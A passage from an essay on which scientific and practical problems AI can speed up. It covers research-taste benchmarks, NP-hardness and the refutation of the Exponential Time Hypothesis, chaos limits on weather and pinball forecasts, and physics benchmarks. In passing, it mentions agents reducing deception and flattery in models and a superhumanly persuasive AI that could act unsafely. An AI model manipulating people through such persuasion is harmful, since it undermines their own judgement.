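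Lean doesn't remove every need for human judgement. Experts still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they care about, as Yates (2026) explained in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. A checker can also confirm that a statement is true without helping anyone understand why.

Difficulty for people is therefore a poor guide to difficulty for AI. The criteria were a better guide, but they showed only that thinking was all the proof still needed. No one could have used them to predict whether it would come in 2026 or 2060.

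### Judging research proposals

Choosing which research to do is close to the opposite case. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for revised judgements that they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed at about chance level.

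With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than chance. The 77% also overstates how well people do, since it comes from pairs chosen because someone had a strong preference. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Still, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, and little of that ability seems to have carried over to this task.

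The test measures agreement with researchers, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks whenever it was right and they were wrong. Carrying out both projects would show which was more useful, but that could take months or years. Until someone does it, a low score might mean that the models have poor judgement or only that their judgement differs from the researchers'. Baig and colleagues did find some evidence that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it had started from.

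*IdeaTaste* (2026) has a similar weakness, because it scores models by how closely their proposals match what human researchers went on to publish. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models fell well short. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them gave the worst marks to AI ideas that no human paper shared, which is partial evidence that the models were not merely being original.

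Within the same field, AI does much better on problems where it can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten faults in models, such as deception and flattery, for which public benchmarks already existed. The agents could try a training method, look at the scores and try again, and their best methods beat the ideas of experienced human researchers. We should therefore judge how hard AI safety research will stay for AI one part at a time, because success is easy to check in some parts and not in others.

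### When people are the obstacle

Falk's essay *The hard problems for superintelligence* gives a rival list with no sciences on it. Falk expects AI to be good at proving theorems and finding battery materials, and much worse at getting patients to take their medicine. The list has four kinds of problem:

- coordination, such as getting the United States and China to agree on AI safety
- habits, such as diet, exercise and smoking
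- values, such as religious conflicts, where people seldom change their minds because of an argument
- distribution, where someone would have to give up a privilege

For all four of these, finding an answer is often the easy part. Smokers know they should stop, and Falk argues that the world could end starvation without inventing anything. All four would come under just one of Amodei's five items, constraints from humans. The two lists differ mainly because Amodei asks what slows discovery, while Falk asks what stops people from acting on what they already know.

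Falk may underrate how often a discovery can make the human problem smaller. Decades of diet advice did little to reduce obesity, but drugs such as semaglutide then helped many people lose weight by reducing their appetite. Cheap clean energy could similarly reduce what countries must sacrifice to agree on climate policy. It's harder to think of an invention that would settle a religious conflict. Falk also allows that a superhumanly persuasive AI might solve problems on the list, in ways that could be very unsafe.

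### A procedure

The criteria fit together as a series of questions to ask about any problem:

1. What exactly is the question, and what would an answer look like? If nobody can say, split the problem into parts until someone can.
2. Do existing data and theory determine the answer? If two different answers fit everything known, the problem is measurement-limited.
3. If they do, is there a trusted model that only needs more calculation? Then it is compute-limited. Otherwise it is intelligence-heavy.
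4. How would anyone know that an answer was right, and what would each check cost in money and time?
5. Could an AI practise, with feedback that is quick and hard to fool?
6. Once someone has the answer, do people or physical laws stand in the way of using it?
7. What new instrument, simulator or dataset would change the replies to questions 2 to 5, and could AI help to build it?

The search for a room-temperature superconductor is a good problem to try this on. A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance, but the known ones work only when they are very cold or under enormous pressure. The pressure matters for question 1, because a material that has to be squeezed between two diamonds can't be used in a power line. It is therefore better to ask for the formula of a material that superconducts at 20 °C and ordinary pressure, along with a recipe for making it. A failed search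 wouldn't prove that no such material exists.

The answer to question 2 differs between two families of superconductors. Physicists understand one family well enough to calculate roughly how warm a given material can get before it stops superconducting, so the search there is mostly compute-limited. They have no agreed theory for the other family, which includes some of the best materials known. Progress on it might come from a better theory built on existing data, which would make it intelligence-heavy, or it might need new measurements. Nobody can be sure which until one of these approaches works.

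Once laboratories have a sample of a material, they can reliably check whether it superconducts by measuring its resistance and seeing whether it pushes out a magnetic field. When a team in South Korea announced in 2023 that a material called LK-99 superconducted at room temperature, other laboratories had largely refuted the claim within about a month.

Getting the sample takes the most resources. *The Verifier and Nature* describes materials research as a funnel, in which a compound that should be stable may be impossible to make, and one that chemists can make may be useless. GNoME, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, including about 380,000 stable candidates. Outside laboratories have made a little over 700 of those candidates, or about 0.2%, mostly because they have tried so few.

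An AI can practise, but slowly. Robotic laboratories can choose an experiment, run it and use the result to choose the next, but they may wait up to an hour for a single reaction. Failed attempts can still provide useful feedback. A material that superconducts at −150 °C doesn't meet the goal, but the AI learns more from it than from one that never superconducts.

On question 6, few people would object to a better superconductor, but one that works at ordinary pressure may not exist. If it does, AI should make it much quicker to find good candidates, and progress will then depend on how fast laboratories can test them. The answer to question 7 is a simulator that researchers trust for the poorly understood family. It would move much of the problem from the laboratory to the computer.

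### When the criteria disagree

The procedure doesn't always give a clear answer, and the criteria conflict most in biology. *The Verifier and Nature* ranks biology last of four fields. But *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), which treats AI as a tool for searching large numbers of combinations, contrasts "data-rich biology" with physics, where results that existing theory can't explain are scarce. Amodei is even more optimistic and thinks more talented researchers could make biology's most important discoveries at ten times the present rate.

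He bases this on three signs that a field rewards intelligence. A few people make the big discoveries, often several each, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries, such as CRISPR, could have come years earlier. And successful projects were often small and had few believers, so money alone doesn't explain them. These signs are useful because anyone can look for them in a field's history, but each has another possible explanation. Someone who makes one famous discovery gets a better laboratory and better students, which makes a second more likely, and any discovery can look overdue in hindsight.

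The two sides disagree partly because they are measuring different things. The price of the verifier shows where AI can improve quickly by trial and error, while Amodei's signs show where a better idea is worth the most. These two measures can give opposite rankings. In the table above, an AI that was right twice as often would save $50 on proofs and $50 billion on clinical trials. Good judgement is worth the most in fields where checking is expensive, but an AI also gets the least practice at it there.

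The Atlas excludes both measurement-limited problems and problems that nobody knows how to verify, so a problem's absence from it doesn't show why the problem is hard. For example, a question about dark matter may have to wait for a new telescope, while better instruments won't settle which of two research proposals is better.

Whether a problem needs new experiments can also change over time. Finding a protein's shape used to take a long experiment, but since AlphaFold a computer can do it for many proteins. The opposite happens when theorists have learned all they can from the existing data, and a problem that used to reward thinking has to wait for a new machine. Amodei suggests that particle physics may be nearly at that point.

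Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of the obstacles on his list over time, such as by helping to build a bigger accelerator or by replacing slow animal experiments with faster ones on cells. But he also expects the remaining obstacles to limit what an even more intelligent AI could add. In the LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader asked how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks couldn't be sped up or avoided. That confidence seems justified for physical laws. But whether any other problem has to wait for data depends on the instruments and methods available at the time, so a claim that it does should include the date it was made.

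## Do complexity and chaos set limits that no reasoner can pass?

Whether a problem has to wait for data may change over time, but two branches of mathematics seem to offer permanent limits. Complexity theory studies how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size, and chaos theory studies how quickly a small error grows as a forecast extends further ahead. Some writers conclude from one or the other that even a superintelligence would do only slightly better than people at much of what matters.

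### Exam timetables and NP-hard problems

Suppose a college has to fit 40 exams into ten time slots so that no student has two exams at once. There are 10^40 ways to assign the slots. A clerk can easily check a finished timetable by looking for clashes student by student, but finding one that works may be very hard. If the search fails, it's difficult to be sure that none exists.

Complexity theorists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve that quickly. The class *NP* contains those whose proposed solutions it can check that quickly, such as exam timetabling. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Exam timetabling is also NP-hard.

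The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives other examples in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), such as finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, or colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. Tens of thousands of these problems are equivalent, so either all of them have fast methods or none does. Nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean no fast method exists, but nobody has proved it.

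In the worst case, the number of steps the known methods take grows exponentially, so faster computers don't help much. If each extra exam doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more exams. On a problem where the work grows with the square of its size, the same computer could handle a case about 32 times as large.

*Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI*, a blog essay, argues that NP-hard problems will stay hard however intelligent AI becomes. Everyday examples include seating wedding guests, packing a suitcase under a weight limit and planning errands. Ten errands can be done in more than three million orders, and fifteen in more than a trillion. A reasoner can quickly find a decent route, but finding the best one, or knowing that it is the best, may take work that grows exponentially with the number of errands. The writer Ramez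 Naam has applied similar reasoning to AI itself, arguing that if designing a better mind is a problem of this kind, each improvement will be harder than the last and progress will slow.

### The hypothesis that AI refuted

In October 2026, AI overturned one of the beliefs behind this argument, which concerned an NP-hard problem called 3-SAT. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) explains the problem with switches. Each rule in a list names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The question is whether any setting of all the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have about a thousand possible settings, and a few hundred have more than the observable universe has atoms. Many practical problems in scheduling and chip design can be written in this form.

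In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of switches and c is some constant above zero. A clever method might reduce the exponent, but it would still grow in proportion to n.

An OpenAI system refuted this by finding a *subexponential* method, meaning one whose exponent grows more slowly than n. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent is at most a constant times

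n log log n / √(log n).

OpenAI also published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis, and Anthropic released its own refutation.

The second row of this table is only an illustration of how large such a saving could be. It uses a simpler exponent, which is better than the one OpenAI achieved.

| Number of steps | For 1,000 switches | Time at a billion billion steps a second |
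|---|---|---|
| 2^n | 2^1000, or about 10^301 | More than 10^275 years |
| 2^(n/log₂ n), illustration only | Roughly 2^100, or about 10^30 | Tens of thousands of years |

The saving is enormous, but the puzzle is still too large to solve. OpenAI's actual exponent is worse. For 1,000 switches, it is about 1,050 if we ignore the unknown constant, which is no better than trying every setting.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the choices in OpenAI's paper to calculate when the method would start to save work. With fewer than 2^131071 switches, the method tries every setting. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80, so no computer could store a puzzle big enough for the method to help. Fortnow adds that the method offers nothing new for finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, because translating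 that problem into 3-SAT creates too many extra switches.

The refutation therefore won't help anyone with a timetable, but it weakens the argument that complexity limits every reasoner. Researchers had used the hypothesis to derive many results about which problems are hard. Those results may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them. Anyone who cited it as a limit on all possible minds was relying on a conjecture. P ≠ NP is also a conjecture, though a weaker and safer one.

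AI has also proved that some limits are real. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes a proof from Anthropic about two ways of combining a square table of numbers. Both multiply one number from each row and column, do this in every possible way, and add the results. The *determinant* gives half of the products a minus sign before adding them, while the *permanent* adds them unchanged. For a table with 20 rows, both formulas have about 2.4 billion billion terms. The minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in a few thousand steps. The proof shows that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent if a method may use only addition and multiplication. Because of that restriction, the result doesn't settle P versus NP, although VP versus VNP is its closest algebraic counterpart.

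Experts disagree about how soon P versus NP might be settled. Fortnow doesn't expect AI to settle it soon, because he thinks a proof needs techniques that AI won't find alone. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, wrote in a blog post of 25 November 2026 that he now feels a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. Fortnow admits that he failed to foresee how quickly AI would learn to find proofs, so his forecast may deserve less weight than his mathematical claims.

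### Why hard problems often get solved anyway

Even a proof that P ≠ NP would leave most of the practical questions open. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that complexity theory shows only that neither people nor AIs are omnipotent. The same limits apply to brains and computers, so we can't use them to predict how far apart the two will be in ability.

Gwern first argues that the theorems concern worst cases. P ≠ NP would mean that every fast method fails on some timetables, but those may be timetables no college needs. Real timetables have structure, since most students take courses in one or two departments and the clashes cluster there. Random 3-SAT puzzles also vary a lot in difficulty and are hardest with about 4.3 rules per switch. With far fewer rules, many settings work, and with far more, contradictions appear early.

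Good programs exploit this. A common kind of 3-SAT program sets switches one at a time until it reaches a contradiction, works out which choices caused it, and adds a rule against repeating them. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the new subexponential method will never beat these programs. He is also running out of real problems that still need P = NP, apart from breaking codes, which is different because cryptographers deliberately look for problems that are hard in typical cases too.

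A well-known cartoon in a 1979 textbook shows an employee telling his boss that he can't find a fast method for a problem, but that all these famous people can't either. It implied that you could give up once you had shown a problem to be this hard. *AI and Intro Theory* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2025) treats that result as a reason to try other approaches.

One approach is to accept an approximate answer. Gwern's example is a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, for which researchers had found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length by 2007. They could establish this without knowing the shortest route, because mathematicians can prove a lower bound on its length and compare the route they found with that bound. Arguments about everyday tasks usually have no such independent estimate of the best possible result.

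Another way to deal with a hard problem is to change it. A college that can't fit its exams into ten slots can add an eleventh, and a traveller can leave a coat at home. A warehouse robot with poor vision can find its way if someone puts barcodes on the floor. Choosing well which constraints to relax may help more than a better search method.

Finally, Gwern argues that a small advantage can be decisive. By his calculation, a chess engine that takes 94% of the points against Magnus Carlsen would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. A shipping company with a profit margin of a few per cent would gain a lot by cutting costs by one or two per cent.

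These replies convincingly answer the claim that complexity makes superhuman AI impossible or unimportant, but they don't show that every such task leaves much room for improvement. If a shipping company's routes are already within 0.05% of the shortest possible, a more intelligent planner can't save another 1% by shortening them. It would have to find savings elsewhere, such as in what to ship. Gwern also argues that better hardware and code would let an AI solve much larger problems. They help a lot when the number of steps grows with the square of the problem's size, but if each extra exam really does double the work, a million times more computing power handles only about 20 more exams.

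In the comments on *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard*, its author mostly agreed with Gwern and called complexity "a soft limit in some circumstances", which seems about right. Complexity makes it hard to solve the worst cases of large problems exactly. This matters most where approximations are poor, where an opponent picks the cases, and in some areas of science and strategy, such as exact quantum calculations and finding equilibria in games.

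### Processes with no shortcut

The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram has proposed a different limit, which he calls *computational irreducibility*. Some processes have shortcuts, so an astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a hundred years without working through every day in between. For others, Wolfram argues, the only way to learn the outcome is to carry out every step. One of his examples is Rule 30, which determines the next colour of each cell in a row of black and white cells from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The rule fits on one line, but the pattern it makes looks random.

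If a process is irreducible, even a reasoner who knows its rules and starting state perfectly has to work through its steps to learn the outcome. Alan Turing proved something similar in his halting theorem, which shows that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. It's much harder to prove that a particular natural process is irreducible, and Wolfram's claim that many natural processes are irreducible is mostly conjecture.

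Irreducibility is also a weaker limit than it may seem. It rules out shortcuts, but a computer may still run the steps much faster than nature does, and people seldom need every detail. For example, no one can track all the molecules of air in a tyre, but a cheap gauge measures the pressure.

### How far ahead can anyone forecast?

Chaos limits forecasts even when the calculation is easy, because nobody knows the starting state perfectly. Let δ be the error in measuring the present, and suppose that errors grow exponentially at a rate λ. After a time t the error is

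δ × e^(λt).

Let Δ be the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. The forecast fails when δ × e^(λT) = Δ. Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives the *prediction horizon*:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.1 °C, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error exceeds 3 °C. Then the error's growth rate, λ, is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 a day, and the horizon is about ten days. Thermometers a thousand times more accurate would extend the horizon by (ln 1,000)/0.35, or about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement would add only about 20 more. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns.

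A more intelligent forecaster could reduce δ by combining the same measurements more skilfully. It could also correct errors in the model, which the formula doesn't account for. But it couldn't change λ, which is a property of the atmosphere.

### The weather

The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than the formula suggests, because errors grow faster at small scales. An error in the position of a thundercloud may double in less than an hour, while an error in a large storm system takes days to double. Forecasters who measure smaller features therefore face errors that grow faster. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this could give some flows a finite prediction horizon, however precise the measurements, unless they were perfect.

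A simplified calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose an error takes four days to spread from features of one size to features twice as large. In an idealised turbulent fluid, the same step takes about 37% less time each time the size halves. The time gained by measuring ever smaller features is then

4 + 2.5 + 1.6 + 1.0 + 0.6 + …

days, which never adds up to more than about 11. The first four terms already give about nine, so even an endless series of better instruments would add less than two days.

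Weather scientists usually put the practical limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. In 2019, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that measuring the starting state of the atmosphere ten times more accurately could extend forecasts in the middle latitudes by up to five days. They expected much less improvement for small features such as thunderstorms.

AI has improved forecasts mostly within that limit. In 2024, Google DeepMind published GenCast, a model that learned from decades of past weather. It generates many forecasts from the same recent weather, each using different random noise, so it can estimate the chance of each outcome. It was more accurate than the leading European system of the same kind on about 97% of the measures tested, at lead times up to 15 days. So existing data could be used better, even in a field where physicists already had good equations and large computers.

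A 2025 experiment challenged the two-week limit. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim took GraphCast, another DeepMind weather model, and searched for starting states that would make its forecasts match the actual weather. Errors at ten days fell by 86% on average, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days.

Nobody could use this method to forecast next month's weather, because it needs that weather to find the starting state. Some of the improvement also seems to come from compensating for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, errors fell by at most 21%, and the benefit peaked at four days. An earlier study by Tobias Selz and George Craig found that Pangu-Weather failed to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. If other AI models have the same fault, they could make the atmosphere look more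 predictable than it is. The two-week limit is therefore an estimate that could change, but no one has yet beaten it by a wide margin with a real forecast.

### Infinite speeds and real storms

The 2026 AI proofs about fluid flow don't make the weather more predictable. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move, and one of the most famous problems in mathematics was whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. In September, OpenAI's system showed that it doesn't. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* describes the result as a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth and breaks down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on it. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a flow can break down without an outside force, which Terence Tao discussed in *Unforced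 Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

At such a breakdown, or "blow-up", the equations give an infinite speed, which Scientific American points out is impossible in nature. A real fluid is made of molecules, so the equations stop describing it well before that point. Weather models also can't represent such tiny features, because they divide the air into blocks that are usually kilometres wide.

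The opposite answer, that every flow stays smooth forever, wouldn't have helped forecasters either, because two flows that began almost identically could still end up very different. The proofs settled what the equations imply when the starting state is known exactly, but forecasters' main problem is that they never know it exactly.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates a prediction horizon for a much simpler system. Three disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has radius R = 2 cm, and the gaps between them are at least L = 5 cm wide. A player launches a ball and wants it to keep bouncing between the disks.

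Imagine two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance db apart. Because the disk is round, they hit it at slightly different angles:

1. If a ball's path passes a distance b from the disk's centre, it hits at an angle θ given by b = R sin θ. So the two angles differ by dθ = db/(R cos θ), which is at least db/R.
2. The balls bounce off at the same angle at which they arrive, so afterwards their directions differ by 2dθ.
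3. By the time they have travelled the distance L to the next disk, they are at least 2L dθ apart, which is at least (2L/R) db.

With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so the distance between the balls grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If they start the width of an atom apart, about 10^−10 metres, then after 12 bounces they will be 5^12 times further apart, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than a disk's radius, so one ball could hit the centre of a disk that the other misses.

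No launcher can be precise enough to get around this. Under quantum mechanics, fixing the ball's position much more precisely makes its speed less certain, so even a perfect reasoner can't predict its path after about 12 bounces.

By the same formula, a launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre gives a horizon of only about three bounces. Better equipment could raise that to the limit of 12, but extra intelligence would barely help a player who can't improve the equipment.

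### Steering instead of forecasting

Heninger himself points out that some people are very good at real pinball. They avoid most of the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on a flipper, holding it still, and sending it up a ramp that scores points and brings it back. Heninger takes this as evidence that chaos makes planning useless where it occurs, but these players' success also shows that someone can do extremely well without a long forecast.

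A system can sometimes be controlled even when its long-term behaviour can't be predicted. Suppose Heninger's ball is made of steel, and a fast camera and a magnet can correct its path after every bounce. Each bounce increases an error of a tenth of a millimetre to half a millimetre, and the magnet reduces it to a tenth again, so the ball never escapes. The machine needs to predict only one bounce at a time. People balance a broom on one hand in the same way, and experimental fusion reactors adjust their magnets thousands of times a second to hold an unstable cloud of hot gas in place.

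Gwern quotes Freeman Dyson's summary of a lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann, who hoped that people would predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Instability can help with control, because a small push in the right place has a large effect. But choosing that push requires a forecast at least as long as the delay before it works. Control also requires sensors that detect the error in time and something strong enough to correct it. A magnet can correct the position of a steel ball, but nobody has anything comparable for a hurricane, so the obstacle to controlling the weather may be equipment more than intelligence.

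Being able to control an outcome also changes what counts as a good forecast. A city that can't predict a flood six months ahead can still build a strong enough barrier if it knows what kinds of flood are likely.

### Patterns that survive chaos

The flood barrier relies on statistics, which are often predictable even when individual events aren't. No one can tell whether it will rain in Lisbon on a particular day next April, but old records give a good idea of how many wet days to expect. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding such patterns. They warn that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably or depend on how the system started. In those systems, old records are a poor guide to averages too.

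Even where prediction has a limit, people may not have reached it. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) answers the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argued that beyond some point more computing power won't help because uncertainty becomes the main obstacle. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees little reason to think human ability is close to them. Weather forecasting once relied mostly on guesswork and became a science only after meteorologists developed better theories.

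Sotala also cites a forecasting tournament on world events, in which the best forecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. The horizon formula suggests that if chaos had been limiting everyone, the best forecasters would have needed far more precise data. Tripling T requires cubing Δ/δ, so if that ratio were 100, it would have to rise to a million, which would take data 10,000 times more precise. The best forecasters had no such data, so the others had probably stopped well short of the horizon. World events may not follow the formula closely, but the gap is still hard to explain if everyone was near the same limit.

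According to research Sotala describes, people imagining how a situation will develop usually follow about three causes through six steps. An AI could follow thousands. It also wouldn't need to foresee everything, since it could keep revising a short plan as events unfolded, as a good chess player does.

What Noah Smith calls "cloud laws", regularities too diffuse for people to grasp, would give AI another way to improve. On Noahpinion, he suggests that plasma, for example, may follow such laws instead of being "unknowable chaos". AI could then control plasma reliably even if nobody could explain its behavior in a textbook.

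AI weather models offer some support for the idea. GraphCast learned to forecast from about 40 years of weather records, without being given the equations of fluid flow. But physicists already knew those equations, so GraphCast found a better way to use known regularities and may not have found a new law. A cloud law couldn't recover information that chaos has destroyed. It might predict the average effect of a million small eddies on a storm, but not where each eddy will be next week.

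It's hard to tell in advance whether a process has undiscovered cloud laws or is simply chaotic. Researchers can train larger models on more data and see whether forecasts keep improving. If they do, there were still patterns to find, but if they stop, the cause could be chaos, poor data or a badly designed model. For the weather, scientists can narrow this down by running a trusted physical model twice from almost the same start and measuring how quickly the runs separate. No one has a model of an economy good enough for that test.

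## What is left in physics when AI can do the calculations?

Theoretical physicists spend much of their time calculating. They start with trusted equations and a clear question, and working out the answer without a mistake can take days or years. During 2026, AI became so good at this that physicists ran short of calculations to test it with. Physicists still don't know how gravity fits together with quantum mechanics, which is perhaps the deepest question in the field.

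### Fifty unpublished problems

In spring 2026, Suvrat Raju, a theorist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, gave an AI model a problem that he had solved but never published, since a model might remember a published answer. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that the model got the problem wrong but did better than Raju expected. Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind then asked other physicists for similar problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports how five AI agents did on the 50 problems collected.

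A typical problem would take a world expert about a day, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty much longer. Most contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that the old answer no longer helped. One problem is to work out the four-dimensional version of a black-hole calculation that physicists had done in five dimensions. Another is to find the spacing of the streaks that first form when a fluid flows over a flat plate, which requires building a simulation, running it and analysing the flow. Chandra and colleagues turned the answers into numbers that are hard to guess, so that a program could mark them.

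The agents got one prompt per problem and no hints. They could write and run code, usually for up to eight hours. Each agent tried the whole set twice, once with web search and once without.

| Agent | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without | Cost of the run with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
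| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 at list prices |

Astra's correct answers cost about $2.40 each. Most agents did about as well without web search, even on problems that need detailed formulas from earlier papers, so the models have apparently memorised much of the physics literature.

Scores rose quickly while Raju's team was still preparing the test. In September, he reported that leading models could solve about 60% of the problems. Astra then scored in the high eighties on the finished set. When the team reviewed the answers marked wrong, Astra kept rejecting the experts' answers, and several experts found subtle errors deep in their own calculations. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) reproduces Raju's account of this. After the corrections, Astra's score was 49 out of 50.

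A rise from the high eighties to 98% means that about five of the experts' 50 answers had been wrong, so the experts were right about 90% of the time on problems they had chosen themselves. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because the team seems to have asked for a recheck only where a model disagreed, and a mistake that Astra shared with an expert would have gone unnoticed. Such shared mistakes should be rare, though, because two faulty calculations rarely produce the same long number.

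The one problem Astra missed shows a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. No agent found the solution, which depends partly on a play on words in the question.

Each agent ran only once in each setting, so another run might change a score by a few points. Some of the experts had also used AI to help solve their own problems. Neither weakness could account for much of the change since 2025. That year, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* that the models of the time left most research-level problems unsolved. Later that year, GPT-5 got the best score, 30%, on *CMT-Benchmark* (2025), a set of 50 expert problems in condensed matter physics.

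Astra's score on CritPt, a well-known leaderboard with another set of research-level problems, seems to conflict with this result. It is no higher than the 32% that an earlier OpenAI model scored. However, *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) describes an audit in which physicists at Yale regraded benchmarks of this kind by hand. They found that the grading was faulty and that the best models scored near the maximum on the leading tests. Chandra and colleagues also judge their own problems harder, on average, than CritPt's.

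Raju doesn't plan a second version of the test. He told Kagan-Kans that AI had "hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do". A test like this needs somebody who already has the answer, so it doesn't show how much AI could still improve on calculations too long for anyone to finish.

### Before the calculation

TheoPhysEval starts at a late stage of research. Chandra and colleagues point out that somebody first has to build a theory, find a good question about it and turn that question into a calculation. According to 虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), Daniel Harlow, who studies black holes and quantum gravity at MIT, says he may have done 95% of the work by the time he can calculate anything. If so, instant calculation would save him about 5% of a project, but a physicist who spends 80% of each project calculating would finish five times as fast.

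Faster calculation also changes which ideas are worth trying. A Turkish physicist reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 had reproduced the core of his doctoral thesis in ten hours. The original took him a year and 500 pages of work by hand. Many people who wouldn't spend a year on a hunch would spend ten hours of computer time on it. During an interview, Matthew Schwartz of Harvard counted 20 AI sessions he had running, each with 10 to 20 agents on its own problem. High-energy theorists post more papers than anyone can read. 虎嗅网's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) reports that submissions to the field's main online archive were about 30% higher in January to October than a year earlier. In the previous 20 years they had never grown by more than 8% a year.

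AI still seems to be bad at choosing what to leave out of a problem. Sous gives an example of a good choice. In 1983, Robert Laughlin wanted to explain why electrons in a thin layer, under a strong magnetic field, behave as if they carried fractions of a charge. No computer could follow that many interacting electrons. Laughlin guessed a formula for all of them together that had the right symmetry. Most of the achievement was in knowing what to leave out, and the work earned him a Nobel Prize.

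Chandra and colleagues say that current agents rarely drop a problem that proves too hard and switch to an easier one that is just as interesting. When physicists ask for new problems, the agents dwell on details that people find dull. Chandra and colleagues admit that they can't quantify any of this, and a new generation of models could remove these weaknesses without much warning.

There is already some evidence that AI can be original. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 and a stronger internal OpenAI model helped find a new result about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Alex Lupsasca, a physicist involved in the work who is also employed by OpenAI, called it the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI (Harvard, 2026). Andrew Strominger, another of the physicists, was less sure how much the AI had added. He thought the team might have found the trick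 on its own the next day, or might never have found it.

AI's success rate is much lower on problems that nobody has solved. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) collects 82 such problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, all with claims that are comparatively easy to check. Astra's average score was 14%, but other AI models graded the answers without reference answers, so the true figure could be quite different. *PHYRD* (2026) points out that even a numerical result that matches the reference doesn't establish that the argument behind it is valid.

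AI may also leave fewer people with good judgement. Physicists have traditionally developed their intuition by doing long calculations, and Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin doesn't see how students could skip that step. Raju has stopped taking on doctoral students until he has a better idea of what awaits them.

### A proof about a theory physicists already accepted

In October 2026, AI settled a famous problem on the border between physics and mathematics. In 1954, Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills had written down a new type of theory that turned out to describe every fundamental force except gravity. Accelerator experiments have confirmed its predictions for decades. But quantum fields fluctuate at every scale, however small, so straightforward calculations with them give infinite answers. Physicists have recipes for removing the infinities, but nobody had proved that these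 recipes were based on a consistent theory.

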